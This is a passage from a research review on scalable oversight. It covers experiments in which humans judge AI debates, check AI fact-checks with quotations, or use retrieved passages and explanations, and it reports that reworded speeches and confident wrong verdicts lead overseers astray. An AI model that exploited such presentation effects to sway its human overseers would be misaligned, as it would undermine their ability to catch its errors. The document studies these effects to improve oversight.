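Seven of the nine points came from hearing both cases, and the other two came with the debate itself. The speeches contained arguments as well as quotations, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quotations either. Perez and colleagues' results suggest a judge may not need two opponents to get balanced evidence, since their neutral selections worked about as well as the typical selection made for each answer.

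Wording can sway human judges even when the evidence barely changes. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), AI debaters accused different suspects in four detective stories, using only facts from the story. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's later speeches to add jargon, fallacies or length, or to keep returning to facts raised early. These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right.

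The longer speeches also included an extra supporting reason, so they differed in more than style. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect by itself. Liu and colleagues kept only the rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average persuasive speech probably has a smaller effect. Still, the result shows that holding debaters to true facts doesn't protect judges from being swayed by how those facts are presented.

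### Why the results differ when judges can skim the story

Debate appeared to help judges in these experiments but not in those of Parrish and colleagues, where judges could skim the story. Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference: their judges could question the debaters, their debates could continue until the judge was satisfied, and their judges had no access to the full story.

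Later results weaken the first two explanations. Khan and colleagues' judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions, and in Arnesen and colleagues' experiments, AI judges did as well with one round of speeches as with two. Neither result rules out a benefit from skilled human debaters. The more convincing explanation is that the judges couldn't read the story. Judges who can search the text have another way to find the answer and may largely ignore the speeches. Without the text, they have to use the speeches, and they have more room to improve because they start from little more than a guess.

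The studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues gave judges quotations for both answers and tested whether arguments added anything. Both Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues compared two opposing sides with one adviser, so their debate judges gained the other side's quotations as well as its arguments. The findings are therefore compatible, since evidence for both answers could account for most of the benefit in each case and arguments could add little once judges have that evidence.

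## Fact-checking AI answers with web evidence: the Google DeepMind experiments

Raters who fact-checked single sentences from AI answers were right 67.3% of the time without help, and 73.3% of the time when an AI fact-checker showed them web search results and attached quotations. Jain and colleagues ran these experiments at Google DeepMind and also tested eight other displays of the fact-checker's output, including its reasoning, verdict and confidence. None of the eight significantly raised overall accuracy. Quotations helped when the fact-checker's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong, but they made no significant difference in a later round with more experienced raters.

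### Checking one sentence at a time

The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters saw the user's question and the full answer, and judged one sentence from that answer. Three people trained in fact-checking also judged each sentence, and their majority label became the gold label. The researchers dropped any sentence that at least one of the three thought needed no checking.

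The raters were workers on Prolific, an online research platform. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. After a tutorial and a quiz, they worked in one-hour sessions for hourly pay and were told to value quality over quantity. All of them could research the sentence online, whether or not they had help.

Raters could label a sentence accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, and the researchers counted the last three as "inaccurate". Raters could also answer "can't confidently assess", which always counted as a mistake. Help that made raters more willing to choose a label would therefore raise their scores even if their judgment didn't improve.

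The researchers built the AI fact-checker by training Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence for or against each one, and picked the most relevant quotations from the search results. It then explained what the quotations implied for each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. Software checked that the quotations matched the text the search returned.

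For each sentence, the researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was

confidence = valid runs that gave the most common verdict / all valid runs

If 33 runs are valid and 20 of them rate the sentence accurate, the verdict is "accurate" and the confidence is 61%. The confidence could not fall below 50% because the only possible verdicts were accurate and inaccurate.

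One sample display checks a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C. The fact-checker splits the sentence into two claims, that strawberries contain the vitamin and that the amount is a significant part of what a person needs each day. It quotes a health page that sets the daily need at 40 mg, a US government database that gives 58.8 mg per 100 g of strawberries, and a scientific review that gives a range of 5 to 50 mg. It uses the 58.8 mg figure in its reasoning and rates the sentence accurate with 95% confidence. A rater who reads the quotations can see that some strawberries contain far less, which the reasoning omits.

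The fact-checker also differs from an AI system that cites sources for its own answer, because it did not write the sentence it was checking and it looked for contradicting evidence. Its quotations could therefore refute the sentence as well as support it. This makes the results a better guide to quotations from an independent checker than to those an AI system supplies to support its own answer.

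### Sentences on which people beat the AI

In the first round, raters without help judged all 1,918 sentences, with about five ratings for each. Single ratings were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker. Taking the majority rating for each sentence raised human accuracy to 80.6% according to the paper's main text, or 84.7% according to its appendix, both still below the fact-checker's accuracy.

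The fact-checker's confidence predicted its accuracy fairly well. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority was right 71.3% of the time (p = 0.006). The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences, so the raters' 11-point lead may be slightly overstated.

They compared the displays on these 280 sentences because an organisation that combined human and AI ratings would send such sentences to people. This made the test hard for the assistant, whose verdicts were wrong on about 110 of the sentences. The raters did better than it did.

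### Ten conditions

A new round compared nine displays with a no-help condition, using different raters in each condition. Every display with quotations also included the search results. In the debate display, raters saw two full fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't.

In the table, "higher" and "lower" mark statistically significant differences from raters without help, and "no clear change" covers everything else. The 45% is calculated from the other published figures.

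| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% (no clear change) | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% (higher) | 79.3% (higher) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Quotations and reasoning | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and confidence | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
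| Verdict | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% (no clear change) | 86% (higher) | About 45% (lower) |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84% (higher) | Lower |
| Debate | 64.9% (no clear change) | No clear change | No clear change |

The paper gives the accuracy of raters without help as 67.3% in three places and 69.3% in one caption. The higher figure would shrink the gain from quotations to four points, but only 67.3% fits the results split by right and wrong verdicts, since 60.5% of 71.3 plus 39.5% of 61.5 is about 67.4.

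The six-point gain (p = 0.023) is weaker evidence than it would be from a single test, because the experiment compared nine displays with the same baseline. If none of the displays had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one would still produce a p-value that low about 19% of the time. The shared baseline makes 19% only a rough guide, but a single result at this level needs to be replicated.

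Search results with quotations also didn't significantly outperform search results alone (73.3% against 68.7%, p above 0.11). Only this comparison isolates the effect of the quotations, so they may have added little.

It also tests the benefit of having relevant passages picked out, rather than the benefit of access to source text. The search results already included a short extract from each page, which raters could open from a menu, and the fact-checker took its quotations from those extracts. Raters with only the search results could therefore find the same passages themselves.

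Showing raters only the evidence is less leading than stating a verdict, but the choice of quotations can still reveal what the fact-checker concluded. Its reasoning had to use every quotation it selected, so a rater who saw three quotations supporting a sentence could guess the verdict.

The debate display did worst, significantly worse than the quotations (p = 0.003) but not significantly worse than no help. It contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and the researchers suspect that raters gave up on reading it. They also hadn't trained the fact-checker to argue for both sides. Their paper cites earlier work, including a 2023 experiment by Si and colleagues, in which opposing explanations reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. Debate did better in the experiments where judges couldn't see the story and had no other way to find the answer.

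### Right and wrong verdicts

In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the results were ready, Bridgers (2024) warned that help could raise raters' average accuracy while making them less accurate whenever the AI was wrong. The display with quotations, reasoning and a verdict had this effect. Accuracy rose by about 15 points where the verdict was right and fell by about 16 where it was wrong, so the average rose by only 2.5 points.

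When raters saw quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict, their accuracy rose by 8 points where the verdict was right, about half the gain from showing reasoning and verdicts as well. Where the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 2.5 points higher than without help. That difference could easily be chance, because the standard errors published for similar comparisons imply a margin of error of about eight points either way. The result rules out a loss as large as the one with reasoning and verdicts, but not a loss of five points.

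On the 280 sentences, raters gave the same answer as the fact-checker in roughly 58% of ratings without help, 62% with quotations, and 74% with quotations, reasoning and a verdict. These estimates assume that raters rarely chose "can't confidently assess". Raters who saw all three agreed with the fact-checker much more often but weren't much more accurate.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), describes the danger of a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation and always defers to the assistant. The raters in this experiment didn't always defer, and rejected nearly half of the wrong verdicts. However, they had read repeated warnings that the fact-check could be misleading, and people might defer more to a product without those warnings.

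Raters over-relied on the AI even when they saw no quotations or reasoning. Showing them a verdict with a confidence score lowered their accuracy where the AI was wrong (p = 0.042), although this result is much weaker than those for the two displays that combined reasoning with a verdict (both p < 0.001). Showing a verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, also lowered accuracy on those sentences, but not significantly. The researchers had selected all 280 sentences because the AI's confidence scores for them were low, yet the low scores didn't stop raters from following wrong verdicts.

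As Jain and colleagues acknowledge, a wrong verdict can rest on good evidence, so raters may have had sound quotations for many of the roughly 110 sentences with wrong verdicts. The 64.0% is therefore weak evidence of how raters perform when the quotations themselves are misleading. Testing that would require labeling each set of quotations as sound or misleading and comparing how raters perform with each kind.

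People seem to value evidence even when a verdict sways them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which 208 crowd workers named the evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. In the pilot, people who had the evidence and no time limit often read it and paid little attention to the AI's verdict or explanation. The researchers then added a five-minute limit and changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's prediction. Every participant saw the AI's verdict, so the experiment can't show how well people do with evidence alone.

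### Bonuses and time spent

Three more groups could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. One group had no help, another had search results and quotations, and the third had quotations, reasoning and a verdict.

| Help | Accuracy without bonus | Accuracy with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 67.1% |

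None of the three changes was significant. When raters were offered a bonus, the advantage of quotations over no help shrank from 6.0 points to 3.5 and was no longer significant (p = 0.35). This second comparison is compatible with a real benefit, but the first result still needs to be replicated.

The bonus did raise unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences that the fact-checker had got wrong, from about 61% to 67% (p = 0.049). But even with the bonus, raters who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict still relied on them too much, and did much worse on those sentences than unassisted raters offered the same bonus.

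Quotations didn't save time in these experiments. On the 280 sentences, every form of help made raters slower. Search results alone slowed them most, but quotations also added a good deal of time. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters with only search results read them carefully, and that raters with quotations opened the linked pages more often.

Quotations did save time in Parrish and colleagues' reading experiment, but those judges had a short deadline and only one story to search. The fact-checkers could search the whole web, had no deadline for each sentence and were paid by the hour, so they had little reason to stop early. The quotations also gave them more to read and more leads to follow.

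The extra time can't fully explain the gain in accuracy. Raters with only search results spent the longest but improved by just 1.4 points, and the bonus slowed raters without making them significantly more accurate.

### Combining human and AI ratings by confidence

Even with help, raters were less accurate than the fact-checker over the full set of sentences. People could still improve the result if they rated only the sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure. Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the raters' majority vote on the other 280 sentences. The combined accuracy is

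(1,638 × A_AI + 280 × A_people) / 1,918

where A_AI is the fact-checker's accuracy on the sentences it keeps, about 92%, and A_people is the accuracy of the raters' majority on the rest. People judge only 15% of the sentences, so raising their accuracy by ten points adds about 1.5 points to the total.

Using the majority votes from the first round, when raters had no help, combined accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone (p = 0.012), a gain of about 30 sentences out of 1,918. The gain didn't depend on choosing exactly 62% as the cut-off, because a range of cut-offs below 74% beat the AI alone. But the researchers chose the cut-off and tested it on the same sentences, and they acknowledge that a separate set would have been better.

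The comparison of displays had too few ratings per sentence for useful majority votes, so the researchers ran another experiment with search results and quotations, open to everyone who had taken part before. Single ratings on the 280 sentences were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes were right 84.5% of the time. Combined accuracy rose to 91.3%, significantly above the 89.3% reached with unassisted raters (p = 0.001).

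Those two figures come from conditions that differed in more than the quotations. The 91.3% came from a group that included raters who had already done the task and that gave more votes per sentence.

### How much of the gain was practice?

A later round makes it possible to separate these influences. The researchers again collected ratings for all 1,918 sentences, with and without help, and opened the work to all earlier participants. Unassisted accuracy for single ratings rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7%. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, it rose from 67.3% in the round that tested the ten conditions to 74.1%.

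The next table shows who rated the 280 sentences and the resulting combined accuracy. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the combined accuracies. Vote counts are averages over all the sentences each group rated.

| Raters | Votes per sentence | Single ratings right | Majority right | Combined accuracy, all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | – | – | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| First round, no help | 5.3 | – | 71.3% | 89.3% |
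| Added experiment, quotations | 6.4 | 75.1% | 84.5% | 91.3% |
| Later round, no help | 3.6 | 74.1% | About 78% | 90.3% |
| Later round, quotations | 3.6 | About 76% | About 80% | 90.5% |

The later round is the fairest test because both groups came from the same experienced pool and had the same number of votes. Quotations raised combined accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, or about four sentences in 1,918. Their effect on single ratings of the 280 sentences wasn't significant either.

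Experienced raters without quotations reached 90.3%, halfway from 89.3% to 91.3%, even though they gave fewer votes per sentence than the first group. The groups that reached 90.5% and 91.3% both had quotations, so quotations can't explain the gap between them. Single ratings in those two groups were about equally accurate, so the extra votes are the most likely reason. If three raters are each right 75% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is right 84% of the time. With seven such raters, the majority is right 93% of the time. Real raters share some of their mistakes, so they gain less from voting, but more votes still improve accuracy.

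Most of the increase from 89.3% to 91.3% could therefore have come from practice and extra votes. This doesn't affect the earlier difference between raters with and without quotations, which the researchers measured within a single round. Quotations may help people who are new to the task, then become less useful as people learn to find the evidence themselves. The results fit this explanation. Between the two rounds, single ratings without help improved by almost seven points on the 280 sentences, while those with quotations improved by only two or three.

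Practice may not explain all of the change. The researchers compared the averages of two groups, so some of the rise could come from better raters choosing to return. Some people had also gained experience on other teams' fact-checking tasks. In the later round, the same person could take part in several conditions and may have seen a sentence more than once. Someone who had already seen the quotations for a sentence could rely on memory when judging it without help, which would make the two conditions look more alike.

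Experience doesn't always build skill, either. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a four-week study in which 67 people judged news items alone, discussed them with a chatbot and then judged new items without it. The conversations reduced belief in false items, but participants gained no lasting ability to spot misinformation by themselves. In the Google DeepMind study, raters who worked without help had to do their own research, which may be better training than discussing items with a chatbot.

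Displays with verdicts fared worse with the experienced raters. Showing the quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence together lowered the accuracy of single ratings on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004), and combined accuracy from 90.3% to 88.9%. Without the confidence score, combined accuracy was 89.3% and the loss in single ratings was not significant. The full display had caused no overall loss among the less experienced raters, because their gains when the verdict was right offset their losses when it was wrong. The better people are at a task, the more likely a weaker assistant is to lower their accuracy.

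### Combined rating with newer models

Two follow-up studies from 2026, both co-authored by Rishub Jain, tested whether combining human and AI ratings works more widely. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, and more than 420 Prolific workers. The questions covered knowledge, factual accuracy, long texts and detecting deception. This time the researchers set the confidence thresholds using 40% of the items and tested them on the rest.

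Combined accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. The study was far too small to establish a difference of 0.4 points, but the result suggests that the larger gain in the earlier work doesn't automatically carry over. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items, which limits how much any method of combining their answers could improve on the AI alone. The AI's confidence was also a poor indicator of which items those were, and on the deception tasks it distinguished the AI's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

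One of the sources was SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of these correctly, while the majority answer from people was right 81.7% of the time. Xu and colleagues left this set out of the combined ratings because the AI had little room to improve. Human fact-checkers with quotations may still be useful for harder claims, but a stronger AI rater leaves fewer sentences where they can help.

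The same study showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, for questions where its confidence was low. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the second change was not significant. The researchers describe this as over-reliance, but accuracy on the AI's errors didn't fall below the unassisted baseline.

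Voudouris, Africa and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on eight sets of tasks. People and AI made different mistakes on many items, so combining their judgments well could in principle be more accurate than relying on either alone. On average, the methods they tried added little accuracy beyond the better of the two. With the forms of help they tested, raters corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

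## Retrieved passages compared with AI explanations

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that people checking claims based on Wikipedia were right 73% of the time with retrieved passages and 74% of the time with an AI explanation, but took less than half as long with the explanation. When the explanation was wrong, only 35% of the judgments of people who saw it were right, compared with 54% among people who had the passages instead. The model used in the study is now old, but a 2026 experiment with a newer one found a similar trade-off.

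### Accuracy and time with each kind of help

Si and colleagues hired 80 workers on Prolific and split them into five groups of 16. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true, with no time limit. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a collection of claims that people wrote from Wikipedia articles to fool others, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. The instructions discouraged workers from searching the web.

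One group saw only the claim. A second group also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked most relevant. The first paragraph was open, and raters could click to open the others. A third group saw a short explanation, including a verdict, from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model far weaker than current systems. The model was given the same ten paragraphs. The fourth group saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The last group saw the paragraphs and the single explanation, which cited them.

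The paragraphs averaged 188 words, much longer than most attached quotations. The search program picked them for their relevance to the claim, whether they supported or contradicted it. The experiment therefore compares source text with an AI's account of that text. A short quotation that an AI picks to support its own answer falls somewhere between the two.

The single explanation gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table splits every group's results by whether that verdict was right, including the results of groups that never saw the explanation. The overall figures marked "about" are calculated from these split results.

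| What workers saw | All claims | Explanation right | Explanation wrong | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 min |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 min |
| Explanations for both sides | About 69% | 73% | 56% | – |
| Passages and explanation | About 77% | 87% | 43% | 2.7 min |

Workers were clearly more accurate with either passages or explanations than with no help. Groups of 16 are too small to establish a real difference between 73% and 74% accuracy, but the difference in time is statistically significant (p < 0.001). Even the workers with passages can't have read everything, since ten paragraphs would take nearly eight minutes at 240 words a minute.

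The averages hide opposite effects. Compared with passages, explanations raised accuracy by 8 points when they were right and lowered it by 19 when they were wrong. If e is the share of explanations that are wrong, the net effect in percentage points is

8(1 − e) − 19e

which is zero when e is about 30%. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 22% of the claims, close enough to that point for the two kinds of help to look equal. With a more accurate model, explanations would win on average even if people accepted wrong ones just as readily. Accepting every GPT-3.5 explanation without a thought would have scored 78%, about as high as the best group.

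The percentages for wrong explanations are based on only about 70 judgments per group, because each worker saw just four or five such explanations. The published standard deviations imply a margin of error of roughly 16 points on the 14-point drop below the unassisted baseline, so this experiment alone is borderline evidence of over-reliance. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), a randomized experiment on shopping decisions, found a similar pattern. People decided faster with an AI search tool than with a traditional search engine, and about as accurately when the AI's information was reliable, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong.

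Adding an explanation to the passages brought no demonstrable gain in accuracy over passages alone. Accuracy was 8 points higher when the explanation was right (p = 0.07) and 11 points lower when it was wrong, which removed some of the passages' advantage on those claims. The calculated averages were 77% with the explanation and 73% without it, so there may be a modest overall benefit that a comparison with 16 people per group couldn't establish. Adding the explanation didn't save time.

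### How workers caught wrong explanations

Si and colleagues asked workers to describe how they had decided. Those who followed a wrong explanation often said that it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the retrieved passages, even if the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. Others knew nothing about the topic and trusted the explanation. Workers spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones.

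When workers who saw only an explanation rejected a wrong one, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself (41% of cases). One true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 labeled it false, but its explanation gave Osterville, Massachusetts, as his place of death and the Bronx as his burial place. A worker noticed that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

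Workers who also had the passages relied on them for 64% of such rejections and on contradictions for only 16%. The passages let them catch mistakes even when the AI did not contradict itself. That matters more with stronger models, which should contradict themselves less often.

Explanations for both sides reduced over-reliance, raising accuracy from 35% to 56% where the single explanation had been wrong. But accuracy fell from 87% to 73% where the single explanation had been right. Both changes were significant. For example, one false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in history for wins, when he was fifth. The explanation in favour gave his rank as third and attributed this to Wikipedia, while the one against gave it as fifth. Without the passage, workers could not tell which number was made up. In the debates with verified quotations, software could at least show judges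 which words came from the source.

In 42% of their comments, workers said they had weighed which side was more convincing. In another 27%, they noted that both explanations reached the same answer, because GPT-3.5 had failed to argue for the wrong side as instructed. Part of the benefit of seeing both sides therefore came from these failures, and workers might not get the same clue from a more capable model.

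Passages didn't help workers recognise their own mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 1, average confidence was above 0.6 for both right and wrong judgments, though workers with no help were unsure throughout. Workers given passages, with or without an explanation, were more confident than those given only explanations, whether they were right or wrong. Source text seems to have made people feel better informed even when they had misread it or the relevant part was missing.

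### When the search missed the evidence

In 81.5% of cases, the ten paragraphs contained every sentence needed to check the claim, and in 93% they contained at least one. GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict 80.4% of the time when the evidence was complete and 67.6% of the time when it was incomplete.

Workers with any kind of help were also less accurate on claims with incomplete evidence, and the drop was large in both groups that saw passages. Workers with no help showed no such drop, so the missing evidence is a more likely cause than the claims being harder.

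One false claim was that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. A worker with both passages and an explanation found a couple of tours mentioned in the passages but nothing about eleven, and judged the claim true despite a correct explanation that the evidence didn't support it. The worker couldn't tell whether the search had missed the other tours or they had never happened. Replacing the passages with an explanation doesn't solve this problem, because the AI writes the explanation from the same search results.

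Supplying the missing text seems to help. *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (Goyal, Briakou and colleagues, 2023) studied answers that people couldn't check from the displayed passage alone. In one example, the reader had to already know that Alicia Vikander is Swedish. When the researchers added the necessary background, people identified more wrong answers and relied less on the AI. An attached quotation can also leave out information needed to check an answer, as did the clinical quotations that supported only part of a recommendation.

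### The same comparison with newer models

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared passages with explanations in a larger experiment. 162 Prolific workers checked answers that an AI system had apparently extracted from three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers produced the wrong answers by asking GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model from 2025, for plausible but incorrect ones.

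Each worker got either the full article, the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, or an explanation, also written by GPT-OSS-20B. Workers in the last two groups couldn't open the article.

The paper gives overall accuracy and the share of answers that workers accepted. If 30% of answers are wrong, accuracy on the wrong ones is

a_w = (accuracy − share accepted + 0.3) / 0.6

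The figures marked "about" in the next table come from this formula.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time when correct | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct overall | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Correct when the answer was right | About 91% | About 84% | About 98% |
| Correct when the answer was wrong | About 74% | About 81% | About 40% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
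| Trust in the AI that gave the answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.08), and the groups were equally confident. But workers with explanations missed most of the wrong answers, and this difference between the groups was significant (p < 0.001). Workers with paragraphs took 13 seconds less per answer than those with the full article and caught at least as many errors, but they rejected more of the right answers.

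Two features of the design probably made the contrast sharper than it would be in practice. First, the instructions told workers that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but the prompt told the model to justify the answer. (It sometimes explained why the answer was wrong anyway.) Workers therefore had good reason to treat a one-sided defence as an independent check. Second, the paragraphs may have made wrong answers unusually easy to reject. One wrong answer placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada, which no paragraph from the article could have supported.

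For short facts such as a location, accuracy was similar in all three groups. For lists and summaries, workers with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than those with paragraphs, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.08). Three paragraphs can easily omit one item of a list. Irons and colleagues suggest that people with too little evidence preferred to reject the answer, which would explain why the group with paragraphs accepted so few answers.

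The evidence so far suggests that stronger models do not write explanations that expose their own mistakes. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured how well the reasoning given with an answer helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. They sorted answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly without the reasoning. They then averaged raters' accuracy across the groups, so that someone who accepts every answer scores 50%.

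Across seven models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, the more accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because the raters, which were also AI models, missed more of their errors. In a small test with 40 mathematics problems, 19 students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning. The study used mathematics and general knowledge questions without retrieved passages, so it doesn't repeat Si and colleagues' comparison, but it is a reason not to assume that their result was due only to an old model.

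### Evidence with its source removed

In the 2026 fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, all 208 participants could read the evidence, and only the explanation varied. Each person assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites, with verdicts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 2024. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and the third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Participants could click to open two excerpts of evidence on the same screen.

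Participants said they relied on the evidence for 67.8% of their decisions, the explanation for 51.8%, the verdict for 41.1% and the certainty score for 31.0%. They could name more than one of these for each decision. Click records support these self-reports. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both excerpts for every claim, and only three never opened any.

One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. These were a Canadian professor's real words, but they were misleading out of context. The first excerpt explained that a meme had cut the rest of the passage, which said that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less.

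Participants accepted 35.7% of the wrong verdicts, and the share didn't differ significantly between groups. With evidence close at hand, explanations seem to have done less harm than in Si and colleagues' experiment. But the two results are hard to compare because Warren and colleagues' participants could choose to do more research, a safe option that Si and colleagues' workers lacked. Also, only four of the eight claims had wrong verdicts, so one unusual claim could shift the results.

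*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a thesis by a co-author of the study, includes a later version of it. The thesis adds that people agreed with the AI 50% of the time when they reported using the evidence and 64% of the time when they didn't. The evidence may have made them more critical, but people who already doubted a verdict may also have been more likely to consult it. Participants with less trust in the AI did use the evidence more. Half of the verdicts were wrong, so 64% agreement was too high, but lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgment.

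The researchers removed the names of the sources so that participants would not judge a claim by a website's reputation, and asked them to assume that the evidence was reasonably reliable. Participants tried to judge its quality anyway, looking for clues in the format, the language and above all the statistics. Some treated evidence with numbers as more credible, although they could not tell from the numbers who had produced them. Others complained that without a source they "found it difficult to fully trust" the evidence. Raters may make similar guesses about an attached quotation with no visible source, and a precise figure could lead them to trust a poor one.

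### Does a verdict replace reading?

Irons and colleagues explain their results with a distinction from research on automation between tools that only find information and tools that also recommend a decision. Someone who already has a recommendation can stop reading, and then knows too little about the source to notice a mistake. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the related argument that explanations in general improve decisions only if they let people verify the AI's answer.

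Warren and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that explanations displace reading. They assigned written explanations at random, and 55 to 57% of participants who received one opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of those who did not.

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) used learning as a sign of whether people had thought about what they read. In its experiments, people who received a recommendation with an explanation made better decisions but learned nothing from it, even if they had first made their own choice. People who received only the explanation and had to decide for themselves made better decisions and also learned. This suggests that the recommendation, more than the AI's prose, lets people skip the thinking. It also fits Jain and colleagues' finding that quotations did no detectable harm until the AI's reasoning and verdict accompanied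 them.

Links to sources show a similar pattern. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people AI answers to hard questions, with or without an explanation and with or without links. The material came from ChatGPT and Perplexity in 2024. When the AI's answer was wrong, people were right 21.8% of the time with the answer alone, 31.8% with links, 17.2% with an explanation and 23.1% with both. Adding an explanation therefore removed most of the benefit of the links. People clicked slightly less often when they had an explanation, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.086) and most participants never clicked, so reduced reading can be at most part of the reason.

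Some results don't fit the idea that a verdict simply replaces reading. In Si and colleagues' experiment, workers with both passages and an explanation took slightly longer than those with passages alone, so they must have read a good deal of the source text. Yet when the explanation was wrong, they judged only 43% of claims correctly, compared with 54% for workers with passages alone. The difference could be due to chance in groups this small, but the reading didn't protect them from wrong explanations. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the groups that opened less evidence did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts.

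A verdict may also change how people interpret what they read. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers answers by GPT-4, a 2023 model, to specialist questions in law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The freelancers then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. On average, the research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. No participants received quotations or retrieved passages, so the experiment can't show whether those would have helped. But a worker who reads ten paragraphs after seeing a verdict could easily make the same mistake of looking for support and treating the absence of a contradiction as confirmation.

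## Highlighted passages for crowd workers and for specialists

Highlights add no new text, so they mainly help by showing raters where to look. In the largest experiment on highlights, crowd workers who saw mostly useful ones were up to 44% faster than those who saw none, but not significantly more accurate. Poor highlights could lower their accuracy. Specialists who assess clinical trials also seem to save time, but they saw the software's verdict as well as its highlights. In the one direct comparison of experts and novices, a quiz experiment, computer help benefited both groups, but novices trusted it too much.

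### Screening abstracts and product reviews

Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, gave crowd workers three screening tasks. In two, workers read abstracts as if choosing papers for a systematic review, which collects and appraises all the research on a question. They looked for papers about adults aged 60 or over in one task and papers about technology for online social contact in the other. The third task, deciding whether an Amazon review was about a book, was much easier.

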